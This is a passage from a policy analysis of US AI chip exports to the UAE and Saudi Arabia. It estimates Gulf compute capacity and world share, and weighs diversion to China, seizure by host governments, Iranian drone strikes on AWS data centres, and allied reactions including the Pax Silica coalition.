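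Epoch AI keeps separate data on sites and on sales. For sites, its researchers identify cooling equipment in satellite images, estimate how much heat it can remove, and work back to the power of the computers. If they don't know the number of chips, they calculate it:

Chips = computing power supply ÷ (rated power per chip × overhead)

The overhead is about 1.74 for a standard rack of Blackwell chips. Epoch AI then converts the total into "H100 equivalents" by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's.

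Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company revenue, prices and disclosures to estimate manufacturers' worldwide chip deliveries. Some of those chips have not yet been installed, and most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The sales data also do not show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership assigns chips to large American companies and to Chinese customers, and groups most other buyers under "Other" without a full breakdown. Any estimate of the Gulf's share therefore has to compare site data for the Gulf with sales data for the world.

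### From megawatts to chips

At 2 kW per chip, the first two buildings of Stargate UAE can hold 100,000 GB300s. At 60,000 TPP each, those chips would far exceed the AI Diffusion Rule's country limit of 790 million TPP:

100,000 × 60,000 = 6 billion TPP

6 billion ÷ 790 million = 7.6 times the limit

The largest American site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI business. Epoch AI estimates its computing power at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, a measure that counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100s.

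| Quantity | Power | GB300 chips | Multiple of country limit | Multiple of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's licence of November 2025 | 70 MW | 35,000 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | 100,000 | 7.6 | 0.23 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 500,000 | 38 | 1.1 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 2.5 million | 190 | 5.7 |

The first two buildings would also have exceeded the rule's higher limit for an approved national operator, which was 4.27 billion TPP at the end of 2026.

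The results depend on the chip. The next table uses 1.4 kW per H100, based on Epoch AI's observation that a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the country limit | Chips in 5 GW | 5 GW as a multiple of the limit | 5 GW in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 3.6 million | 71 | 3.6 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 2.5 million | 114 | 5.7 million |
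| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,000 | 2.5 million | 190 | 6.3 million |

A GB300 scores two-thirds more than a B200 in TPP but only about a tenth more in H100 equivalents. Most of its extra speed is at 4 bits, which raises TPP but not the 8-bit comparison with the H100. The choice of unit can therefore considerably change an estimate of how much computing power the United States exported.

Newer chips would raise the totals further. Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE imply that the later buildings will have about 75% more computing power per megawatt than the first two, and therefore a newer generation of chips. If the rest of the campus matched those later buildings, the full 5 GW would hold about 11 million H100 equivalents, three times as much as 5 GW of H100s.

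These quantities looked extraordinary in May 2025, when the largest existing cluster had 200,000 high-end chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The article also quoted an unnamed official who thought the most powerful training site of 2029 might be in the UAE. American projects have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 2 million H100 equivalents in January 2028 and Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million at that time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* forecasts 4.2 million for a site in Shackelford County, Texas, by the end of 2028. For the official to be right, much of the remaining 4 GW would probably have to open in one place by 2029, but Emirati officials now expect to spread it over several sites.

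### The Gulf's share of the world total

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. That total had tripled during the year, so sales in 2025 came to roughly 13.3 million. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applying that rate to 2026 gives:

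20 million + (13.3 million × 2.5) ≈ 53 million

This is 2.7 times the total a year earlier, close to the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026. If companies take three months to install chips, about 42 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2026.

Microsoft's 6,800 H100 equivalents in the UAE, the only confirmed capacity in the Gulf, are 0.02% of that total. The true share is higher, since this figure leaves out older chips and anything that opened without an announcement. Adding the chips covered by Microsoft's later licence, the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, and all the chips licensed for Humain gives a generous estimate of about 370,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.9%. Neither figure includes the delayed data centre in Ajman, which could raise the higher estimate to slightly above 1%.

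Even a small share of the world's computing power can be a large increase for the host country. Before the deals, the UAE had 235 MW of data centres of all kinds and Saudi Arabia had 123 MW, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia and UAE race for regional AI supremacy*. Stargate UAE's first two buildings would nearly double the UAE's total.

Estimates for full build-out depend much more on how many chips the rest of the world buys. Informa Connect lists a Humain target of 1.9 GW by 2030. Adding the 5 GW campus gives 6.9 GW, or about 15 million H100 equivalents at the density Epoch AI expects in Stargate UAE's later buildings. The table uses the estimate of 53 million for 2026 and varies the growth of annual chip sales after that. It counts all chips sold, so the Gulf's share of chips in operation would be somewhat higher.

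| Yearly growth in sales after 2026 | World total, end of 2027 | Stargate UAE's share, January 2028 | World total, end of 2030 | Share of 6.9 GW in the Gulf, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 million | 2.3% | 187 million | 8% |
| 1.5-fold | 103 million | 2.0% | 460 million | 3.3% |
| 2-fold | 120 million | 1.7% | 1.05 billion | 1.4% |
| 2.5-fold | 137 million | 1.5% | 2.17 billion | 0.7% |

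The figures for January 2028 are fairly stable, at around 2%. The range for 2030 is wide, and both ends are unlikely. Sales growth of 2.5-fold a year until 2030 would require enormous investment, and You noted that spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year. If sales did not grow, AI companies would probably cancel some Gulf projects too. The fast-growth rows also understate the Gulf's share, because some of the growth would come from better chips that Gulf buyers could also install. If the later Gulf buildings had twice the computing power per megawatt, the 0.7% would become 1.3%. A range of about 1% to 4% seems reasonable if G42 and Humain build everything on time, but there is little reason to expect that from the record so far.

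Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run. The 5 GW campus equals a sixth of that, but it will be a smaller fraction of the world total when it is complete because there will be many more chips by then.

### Location, ownership and use

A count of the coalition's computing power can go by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. The answers often differ:

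| Site | Location | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 (likely) | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's licensed chips | UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft and its customers |
| Humain's planned 50 MW | Saudi Arabia | Humain (likely) | Unnamed American customer |
| Lake Mariner | United States | Fluidstack, a cloud company | Anthropic and G42 |

If Epoch AI is right about G42, Stargate UAE counts as American only when computing power is classified by who uses it. Its first two buildings would add about 15% to the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Lake Mariner, in New York State, is American by location, but an Emirati company uses part of it. Patel and colleagues reported that G42's subsidiary Core42 had 70 MW in upstate New York and 10 MW in Texas.

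AI companies commonly use computing power that they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Renting from G42 is different because the company answers to a foreign government.

Counts by location, owner and user are relevant to different dangers. Location decides which government could seize the chips. The owner can choose new customers when a contract ends, while the user gets the models and the revenue during the contract. Just Security raised particular concern about a campus where G42 owned everything and American companies had exclusive rights to rent their part, because the UAE might later combine all the chips into a national project. Epoch AI's description of Stargate UAE matches the ownership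 half of that arrangement.

American officials have emphasised a fourth role, the operator. According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the United States would authorise advanced data centres abroad only if they worked with approved American operators and cloud providers. An American operator can monitor customers and refuse suspicious ones even if it does not own the chips.

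### Would the chips otherwise have gone to the United States?

Critics of the deals argue that Gulf data centres take the place of American ones. Patel and colleagues argued that the deals would instead give American companies more computing power in total, because American power grids were reaching their limits and the Gulf had spare energy and capital.

The disagreement is about which shortage matters more. A chip is useful only in a building with electricity, so:

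Operating chips = the smaller of chips delivered and chips that powered buildings can hold

If chips are scarcer than electricity, putting 100,000 GB300s in Abu Dhabi leaves 100,000 fewer elsewhere, most likely in the United States. If electricity is scarcer, those chips might otherwise have sat in storage or gone unsold, so installing them in Abu Dhabi adds to the total computing power in use.

The best evidence that chips were scarce is a March 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025. Neither making the memory nor packaging it with the processor depends on where the buyer has electricity. Other signs of scarcity are harder to interpret. The price of renting chips had reportedly risen by about 30% in 2026, but a power shortage would also raise rents by reducing the number of chips in operation.

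The US electricity supply has not prevented very large data centre projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Developers have avoided some of the grid's limits by generating their own electricity, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses gas turbines. Construction in Abu Dhabi has not been unusually fast. Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, and Epoch AI expected them to take about 18 months. The largest data centres in its records generally go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record sites may be the few that secured enough power, so they do not prove that electricity is plentiful in the United States.

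Chips that went to the Gulf in 2025 or 2026 would probably otherwise have gone elsewhere, but the amounts were small. If every chip in Stargate UAE's first two buildings had been bound for the United States instead, the loss to American sites would be about 0.6% of the world's operating computing power. Measured by who uses the chips instead of where they are, the loss could be zero, because OpenAI might have used them in either place. The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would have taken about 4% of the new computing power sold in 2026. Later in the decade, a larger campus could add to the world's computing power instead of drawing it from other sites if chip production catches up with demand and American electricity supply does not.

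Gulf investment in the United States could offset some of the displacement. Patel and colleagues cited G42's existing sites there and a plan by the Saudi developer DataVolt to invest $20 billion in American data centres. But such investment adds capacity only where money is the obstacle, and an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

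Just Security pointed to a slower political effect, since companies that can build in the Gulf have less reason to press for faster permits and more power plants at home. It suggested requiring cloud providers to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, or making later Gulf shipments depend on equal progress in American construction. Without such a condition, the Gulf projects could prolong the power shortage that justified them.

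### What models of planned capacity cannot show

Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, which limits most of its forecasts to two or three years ahead. Its projection for Stargate UAE therefore leaves out the other 4 GW, which SemiAnalysis would have to estimate from plans to produce a figure for 2030. Epoch AI's site data also cover only about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so a Gulf site's absence from the data is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

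The errors are considerable even for known sites. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. With that margin, a 200 MW estimate for Stargate UAE would mean a true figure of roughly 140 to 280 MW, not counting any error about the type of chip.

Plans also change after researchers record them. OpenAI planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 GW, then moved the extra capacity elsewhere. Informa Connect lists targets of the second quarter of 2026 for two Humain sites of about 100 MW each and the third quarter for Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. Those dates passed without a confirmed opening.

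Capacity also differs from use. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically draw 60–80% of the power they could, because chips sit idle or need maintenance, and H100 equivalents measure theoretical peak speed. A satellite image can show that G42 has installed enough cooling for 200 MW, but not whether OpenAI is using the chips to answer questions from customers in Dubai or to train its next model. The rental contracts that would show this are often secret.

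## The security record: diversion, control by host governments and war

Critics of the Gulf deals warned of three dangers: China might obtain the chips or access to them, a Gulf government might seize or misuse the data centres, and an enemy might attack them. The first two dominated the debate in May 2025. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* quoted Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, who expected the Gulf states to keep "hedging their bets" between Washington and Beijing. He also asked how much control Americans would have over equipment "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". Physical attack received much less attention. Just Security mentioned regional instability only as a possible strain on Gulf budgets.

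By December 2026, Iran had damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. No public report appears to document the diversion of AI chips from the UAE, or the seizure of a data centre by a Gulf government. Diversion may still have been a real danger, because it is harder to detect than a drone strike, which customers notice within minutes. A company that passes chips or computing time to a Chinese buyer has strong reasons to hide it.

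### Diversion to China

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told DW's *Trump helps Gulf states become AI powers amid China fears* (2025) that China could benefit from Gulf chips by smuggling them, using them remotely or obtaining the models trained on them. He also thought that Chinese researchers who could not work in the United States might get access to advanced chips by taking jobs in the Gulf. The UAE's outline promises on diversion and customer checks do not address that last risk, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted data centre access for people who had worked for the Chinese state.

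Most of the public evidence concerns G42's conduct before it broke with its Chinese suppliers. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies were investigating the company. Officials feared that it could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42*. Weeks later, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with those suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

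A more serious allegation followed in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had supplied technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. A policy brief by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, repeated the allegation from the Financial Times report, so it is not a second source.

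If the report is accurate, it describes a transfer of software, not American chips, that took place before G42 made its promises. It still matters for the chip deals because a company can keep every chip in Abu Dhabi and give a Chinese partner the results of running them, which counting chips would not reveal.

American officials had known about the intelligence for three years when the Commerce Department authorised chips for G42 in November 2025. A CIA mission that the Wall Street Journal described in July 2026 may partly explain the decision. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, the agency sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the United States could trust G42. He examined its leadership, technology partners and security practices. Over time, Emirati officials also learned from him what Washington wanted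 changed, and G42 replaced Chinese technology and accepted further compliance requirements.

The Journal reported that the mission helped ease suspicions of G42. This is the best public sign that the government relied on more than the company's word. But the assessment is secret, and the officer who examined G42 also helped it meet American demands, so outsiders cannot tell how independent his judgment was.

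Some doubts remained after BIS gave G42 licence-free access in July 2026. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reported that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, called some of the commentary on the decision "inaccurate" and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security. Neither company has published an outside audit that would resolve these doubts.

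A short calculation shows how little the absence of a known case proves. Suppose that someone in May 2025 saw a 30% chance of a serious leak from the Gulf by the end of 2026, and expected the public to hear of only one leak in five. After hearing of none, that person should still put the chance at:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26%

The Gulf companies have also had few opportunities to divert chips. Microsoft controlled the only advanced chips confirmed to be operating in the UAE, and Humain had none confirmed to be operating. A clean record would mean more if G42 and Humain had themselves controlled hundreds of thousands of chips for several years. Outside the Gulf, a senior Democrat in Congress said in December 2026 that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips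 'diverted' to China*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act, which House members introduced during Trump's Gulf trip, would require location verification for advanced chips and oblige chipmakers to report diversion. Congress had not passed the bill by November 2026, when Hancock reported that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was urging its passage. Location checks would help detect smuggling but not remote use, since a chip rented to a Chinese customer stays in the same data center.

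### What a host government could do

A government with jurisdiction over a data centre can give orders to its staff, demand a customer's data, cut the power, stop equipment from leaving the country or send police to take over the site. Just Security warned that the Gulf states might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips if they thought Washington had broken its commitments, or if AI became important enough. Amodei took the risk of expropriation seriously but ranked it below the danger from China.

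American companies and the US government have some defences, and each has a gap:

| Action by the host government | Possible defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demands data or model weights | The operator encrypts them and keeps the keys abroad | The computers normally have to decrypt them while working |
| Threatens to cut off the site | Customers move their work to another country | Other data centres need spare capacity |
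| Seizes the building | The operator revokes log-ins, erases the weights and stops updates | The government still holds working chips |
| Misuses chips that a state-controlled company owns | Washington refuses further exports | The company keeps the chips it already has |

Contracts mainly help with commercial disputes. Arbitration in London could win Microsoft money from G42, but it would not return a seized cluster. An American operator gives more protection against suspicious customers, but its staff in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would still have to obey local law.

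Remote shut-off also has limits. An operator in Seattle can close a cloud service by cancelling the passwords and digital keys that run it, but this does not disable the chips. Someone with physical possession of them could install new software and use them for another model, unless the hardware needed regular permission from abroad to keep working. Location verification would not help either, because a government that seizes a data centre can leave every chip where it is.

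Some commentators have suggested "data embassies", which would put data held in a foreign data centre under American jurisdiction. This would give a company legal grounds to refuse a demand from local authorities, though it would not physically stop anyone from entering the building. When Just Security discussed the idea in 2025, it was unknown whether US officials had adopted it or whether local partners would agree to it.

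The strongest deterrent to seizure is probably the host government's desire for future chips. A Gulf government that seized one cluster could expect to receive no more American chips, and those it had would fall behind newer ones within a few years. This deterrent would be weaker if the UAE already had most of the computing power it wanted, or if Chinese chips became a good substitute.

G42's ownership may also change. UAE officials indicated that the company planned to become a US company with mostly American investors, according to the Journal's report on the July 2026 rule. Those investors would lose money if the UAE seized the chips, but the buildings would remain in the UAE, so the government would have the same physical power over them.

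No Gulf government appears to have seized an American-linked data centre or threatened to switch one off. A seizure would be harder to hide than a leak, so the lack of reports is better evidence that none has occurred. However, there was little to seize while Stargate UAE was still under construction. Governments are tempted to expropriate a site only once it is valuable, and these sites are not yet valuable enough.

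Covert misuse is harder to rule out. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote in a partisan report that Peng Xiao once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati government "spy tool". The agencies assessed that the government used the app to track its users' movements and conversations. The allegation predates the chip deals and involves no American data centre, but a government could conduct this kind of surveillance with computing power it had bought legally.

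Some of the protection at Stargate UAE depends on having an American tenant. Officials had presented OpenAI as the first, with plans to take 20% of the 5 GW campus. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to people quoted in the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI did not answer the Journal's questions, though it told Reuters it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE. If no American company took the space, G42 could end up with both the chips and day-to-day control of them.

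### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 2 March, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). A strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged equipment. AWS described structural damage, power failures and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

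AWS had designed its system to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", physically separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. A region's zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other, and their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles (Fortune, 2026). The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so customers' standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

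Backup designs of this kind work well against independent accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of losing at least two that day would be about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.03%. That calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an enemy can choose to hit several zones at once.

Further incidents followed, with varying degrees of confirmation:

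| Date in 2026 | Incident | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE and damage a third in Bahrain | AWS |
| 23–24 March | Drone activity disrupts AWS in Bahrain again | AWS confirmed the disruption but not direct damage |
| 1 April | Iran strikes an AWS site in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire; Amazon declined to comment |
| April | Iran's armed forces threaten Stargate UAE in a video | Reuters reported the threat; no known strike followed |
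| 21 July | Iran claims to have destroyed AWS's central infrastructure in Bahrain | No confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States |

Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported the second incident. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) justified the April strike by alleging that the data centres supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that the IRGC had threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple a day earlier. At least by then, therefore, the targeting was deliberate.

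The July claim is much less certain. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reported that AWS's Bahrain region was already down and that its status page showed no new damage. The newsletter *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) cited a Bloomberg analysis of satellite images that found damage at two sites, apparently from the same attack, but the images did not show how severe the damage was.

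The outages lasted far longer than AWS first expected. MongoDB, a database company that runs services on AWS, kept a public log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On 2 March MongoDB passed on AWS's estimate that recovery would take "at least a day". By 30 April AWS was predicting several months. MongoDB recorded that its customers' systems in Bahrain had stopped working by 1 April and could not be moved elsewhere.

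On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still repairing the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. AWS promised further news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027, about ten months after the first strike.

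These were ordinary cloud sites, and no public report shows that Iran hit Stargate UAE or destroyed any of the AI chips licensed in 2025. But the strikes show that Iran could reach data centres in the Gulf, was willing to attack them because they were American, and could put them out of service for more than half a year. One confirmed case is not enough to estimate how often such attacks will happen, because that depends on future wars and on how well the Gulf states defend the sites.

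Stargate UAE looks more exposed to attack than an average cloud site. Two people confirmed to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. The site will also concentrate about $38 billion of value in one place once it is complete, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### How builders and operators responded

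AWS told its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. Emirati officials began to reconsider the design of the Abu Dhabi campus. They were considering spreading most of it over several sites and adding underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, electronic jamming, and interceptors for drones and missiles. They might also put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. Reuters could not determine how much these changes would raise costs or delay construction.

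The protective measures also create problems. A network of smaller sites is harder to destroy but less suitable for training a single very large model, because training works best when the chips have fast connections to each other. More sites also mean more places to guard against theft. Underground buildings could make it harder for outsiders to estimate the number of chips from satellite images. And if a site holds Emirati military data, Iran has a stronger argument for calling it a military target.

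Companies that sell AI equipment in the Gulf played down the war's effect on their business. In May 2026 Marc Domenech, an Nvidia vice president, said the war had made "sovereign AI" more urgent (The National, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026). The term usually means AI systems that a country runs on its own territory and under its own control. In June, speakers at a forum insisted that major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, 2026). Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence think tank with less commercial interest in the region, also thought the incentives to build in the Gulf remained "for now".

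In October, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said that AI plans in the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Humain and Nvidia announced their 84 MW plan the same month, which partly supports her statement. But Nvidia earns its money when it sells the chips, and the data centres' owners would bear most of the loss from a later missile strike. OpenAI's unsigned lease may better show how companies that would depend on these sites see the risk, although the delay could have other causes.

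## How governments behaved: allies, new partners and Chinese suppliers

OpenAI's unsigned lease is informative because signing it would have committed the company. For the same reason, governments' actions deserve more weight than their statements. A foreign ministry can praise a partnership without giving anything up. Lobbying for months, removing working equipment or turning down a supplier requires a sacrifice, which outsiders can often verify.

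### Protests from the second tier

The AI Diffusion Rule had put 17 EU members, Switzerland, India and Israel in the same tier as the Gulf monarchies. Poland left the fullest public record of protest. Its embassy asked Washington for an explanation within two days, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025) reported that Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, expected the country to use less than 10% of its limit in 2025. That would be fewer than 5,000 H100s. He worried more about later years because he thought American decisions were "arbitrary" and therefore hard to plan around.

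Other Poles objected to Poland's Tier 2 rank. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", in a post quoted in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). He had some grounds, since BIS had set the limits for national operators to keep their clusters about a year behind the most advanced ones. PISM (2025), a Polish foreign policy institute, found the criteria for Tier 1 unclear and questioned the omission of Israel, Switzerland and many EU members. There is much less public evidence that the Israeli, Swiss and Indian governments protested, though they may have complained in private.

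On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission objected to restrictions on "selected" member states. They wrote in their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU should be able to buy advanced chips "without limitations". According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament argued in a question to the Commission that the rule threatened the single market and that its tiers divided member states and endangered the EU's common approach to AI.

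In the EU's single market, companies can normally sell goods across borders without restriction, but the rule would have required a German company buying chips under the Tier 1 exemption to promise not to pass them to a Polish one. The EU also planned to train AI models on European supercomputers, and Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule would derail those plans. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the rule also treated NATO allies unequally.

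Poland then took its case to the Trump administration. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported in February that talks would run until mid-May. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski brought up the export restrictions with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris that month. Standerski later said there was "a big chance" that Poland would move up to Tier 1, according to a news report on Froggyweb.

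The Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule two days before the consultations were due to end. Poland had asked for a higher tier, but instead it could again buy chips without a licence or a limit. The other EU countries in its tier could too, as could Switzerland, India and Israel. None of them received a promise that the limits would not return. The 18 Tier 1 partners kept their access but lost the advantage the rule would have given them over everyone else, including the Gulf states.

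It is hard to tell how much Polish diplomacy contributed, because Microsoft and other technology companies were lobbying for looser restrictions at the same time and had more influence in Washington than a Polish deputy minister did.

### Export packages and bilateral deals

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, AI models, cybersecurity and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell them. The Commerce Department selects which proposals to support. The selected groups can receive government help such as loans and loan guarantees, but they still have to comply with export controls.

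The programme has no tiers, and the order sets no conditions on a buyer's political system. Its purpose is to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Amodei criticised a similar approach in 2026, when he argued against treating AI as a matter of trade policy.

Chavez read the order and the administration's AI Action Plan more favourably. He thought they supported guardrails and enforceable oversight, although he found significant gaps in how the oversight would work. He also considered the Gulf deals among the most concrete expressions of the strategy. But the United States had announced those deals two months before the order, so its negotiators could not have taken the deals' terms from the programme.

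Separate agreements with individual governments dealt with some of the same issues. The United States and the UAE set up an AI Acceleration Partnership in May 2025. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements with Washington that autumn, and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership in November. Chavez expected the chip licences for both Gulf states to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights. The US government has not released the licences, but if they contain those terms, they place stricter requirements on the buyers than the published agreements do.

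In a trade deal in the summer of 2025, the EU also pledged to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips, prevent them from leaking to "destinations of concern" and coordinate with Washington on matters such as export controls, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*. Without a deal, it faced a 30% tariff on its exports. The $40 billion is roughly what Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost. In January, the EU had protested that it might not be allowed to buy enough chips.

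### Who joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest the United States has come to building a formal coalition around AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted seven founding signatories and a total of 25 by August 2026. The table sorts those 25 by how the January 2025 rule classified them.

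| Date of signing | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Israel, Singapore |
| 12 January 2026 | | Qatar |
| 14 January 2026 | | UAE |
| 20 February 2026 | | India |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden | |
| 16 April 2026 | Finland | |
| 17 April 2026 | | Philippines |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway | |
| 23 June 2026 | Germany | Greece |
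| 26 June 2026 | | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy | |

The European Commission also signed for the EU in June 2026. Public lists disagree about a few other cases. Some include the Netherlands, which joined in December 2025 as a partner without signing, and some list Estonia as an observer while others list it as a signatory. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts Taiwan as part of the grouping, but other lists have it as an observer. No further country appears to have signed between August and November 2026, although Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reports that Lithuania's foreign minister announced in September that his country planned to.

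Fifteen of the 25 Pax Silica countries had been in Tier 2, so the initiative put many governments that the Biden administration had kept at a distance in the same group as America's closest allies. Only nine of the 18 foreign members of Tier 1 have signed in their own names. France, Spain and Canada have not. Switzerland and Poland, which had lobbied hard to be in the top tier, have not signed either. The EU's signature covers its absent members to some extent but does not commit each national government to take part.

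Saudi Arabia has not joined Pax Silica, despite its chip deals. The members include the UAE and Qatar, which are hereditary monarchies, and Kazakhstan, which does not hold competitive national elections. Kazakhstan and Singapore also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, so they evidently did not see joining Pax Silica as a choice between Washington and Beijing.

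The EU also had mixed motives. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and links it to a new law meant to strengthen the EU's own chip supply. Some European policymakers worried that membership would reduce the EU's freedom to set its own export controls. The EU is still useful to the coalition, but because it joined partly to become less dependent on others, it may not follow American policy for long.

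### What the members promised

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories agreed to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect investment from dumping and overcapacity, and build trusted data centres and networks. They also said they would "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The passage closest to export controls calls for the signatories to cooperate in enforcing each country's own policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration is not binding and includes no chip quotas, inspections or penalties.

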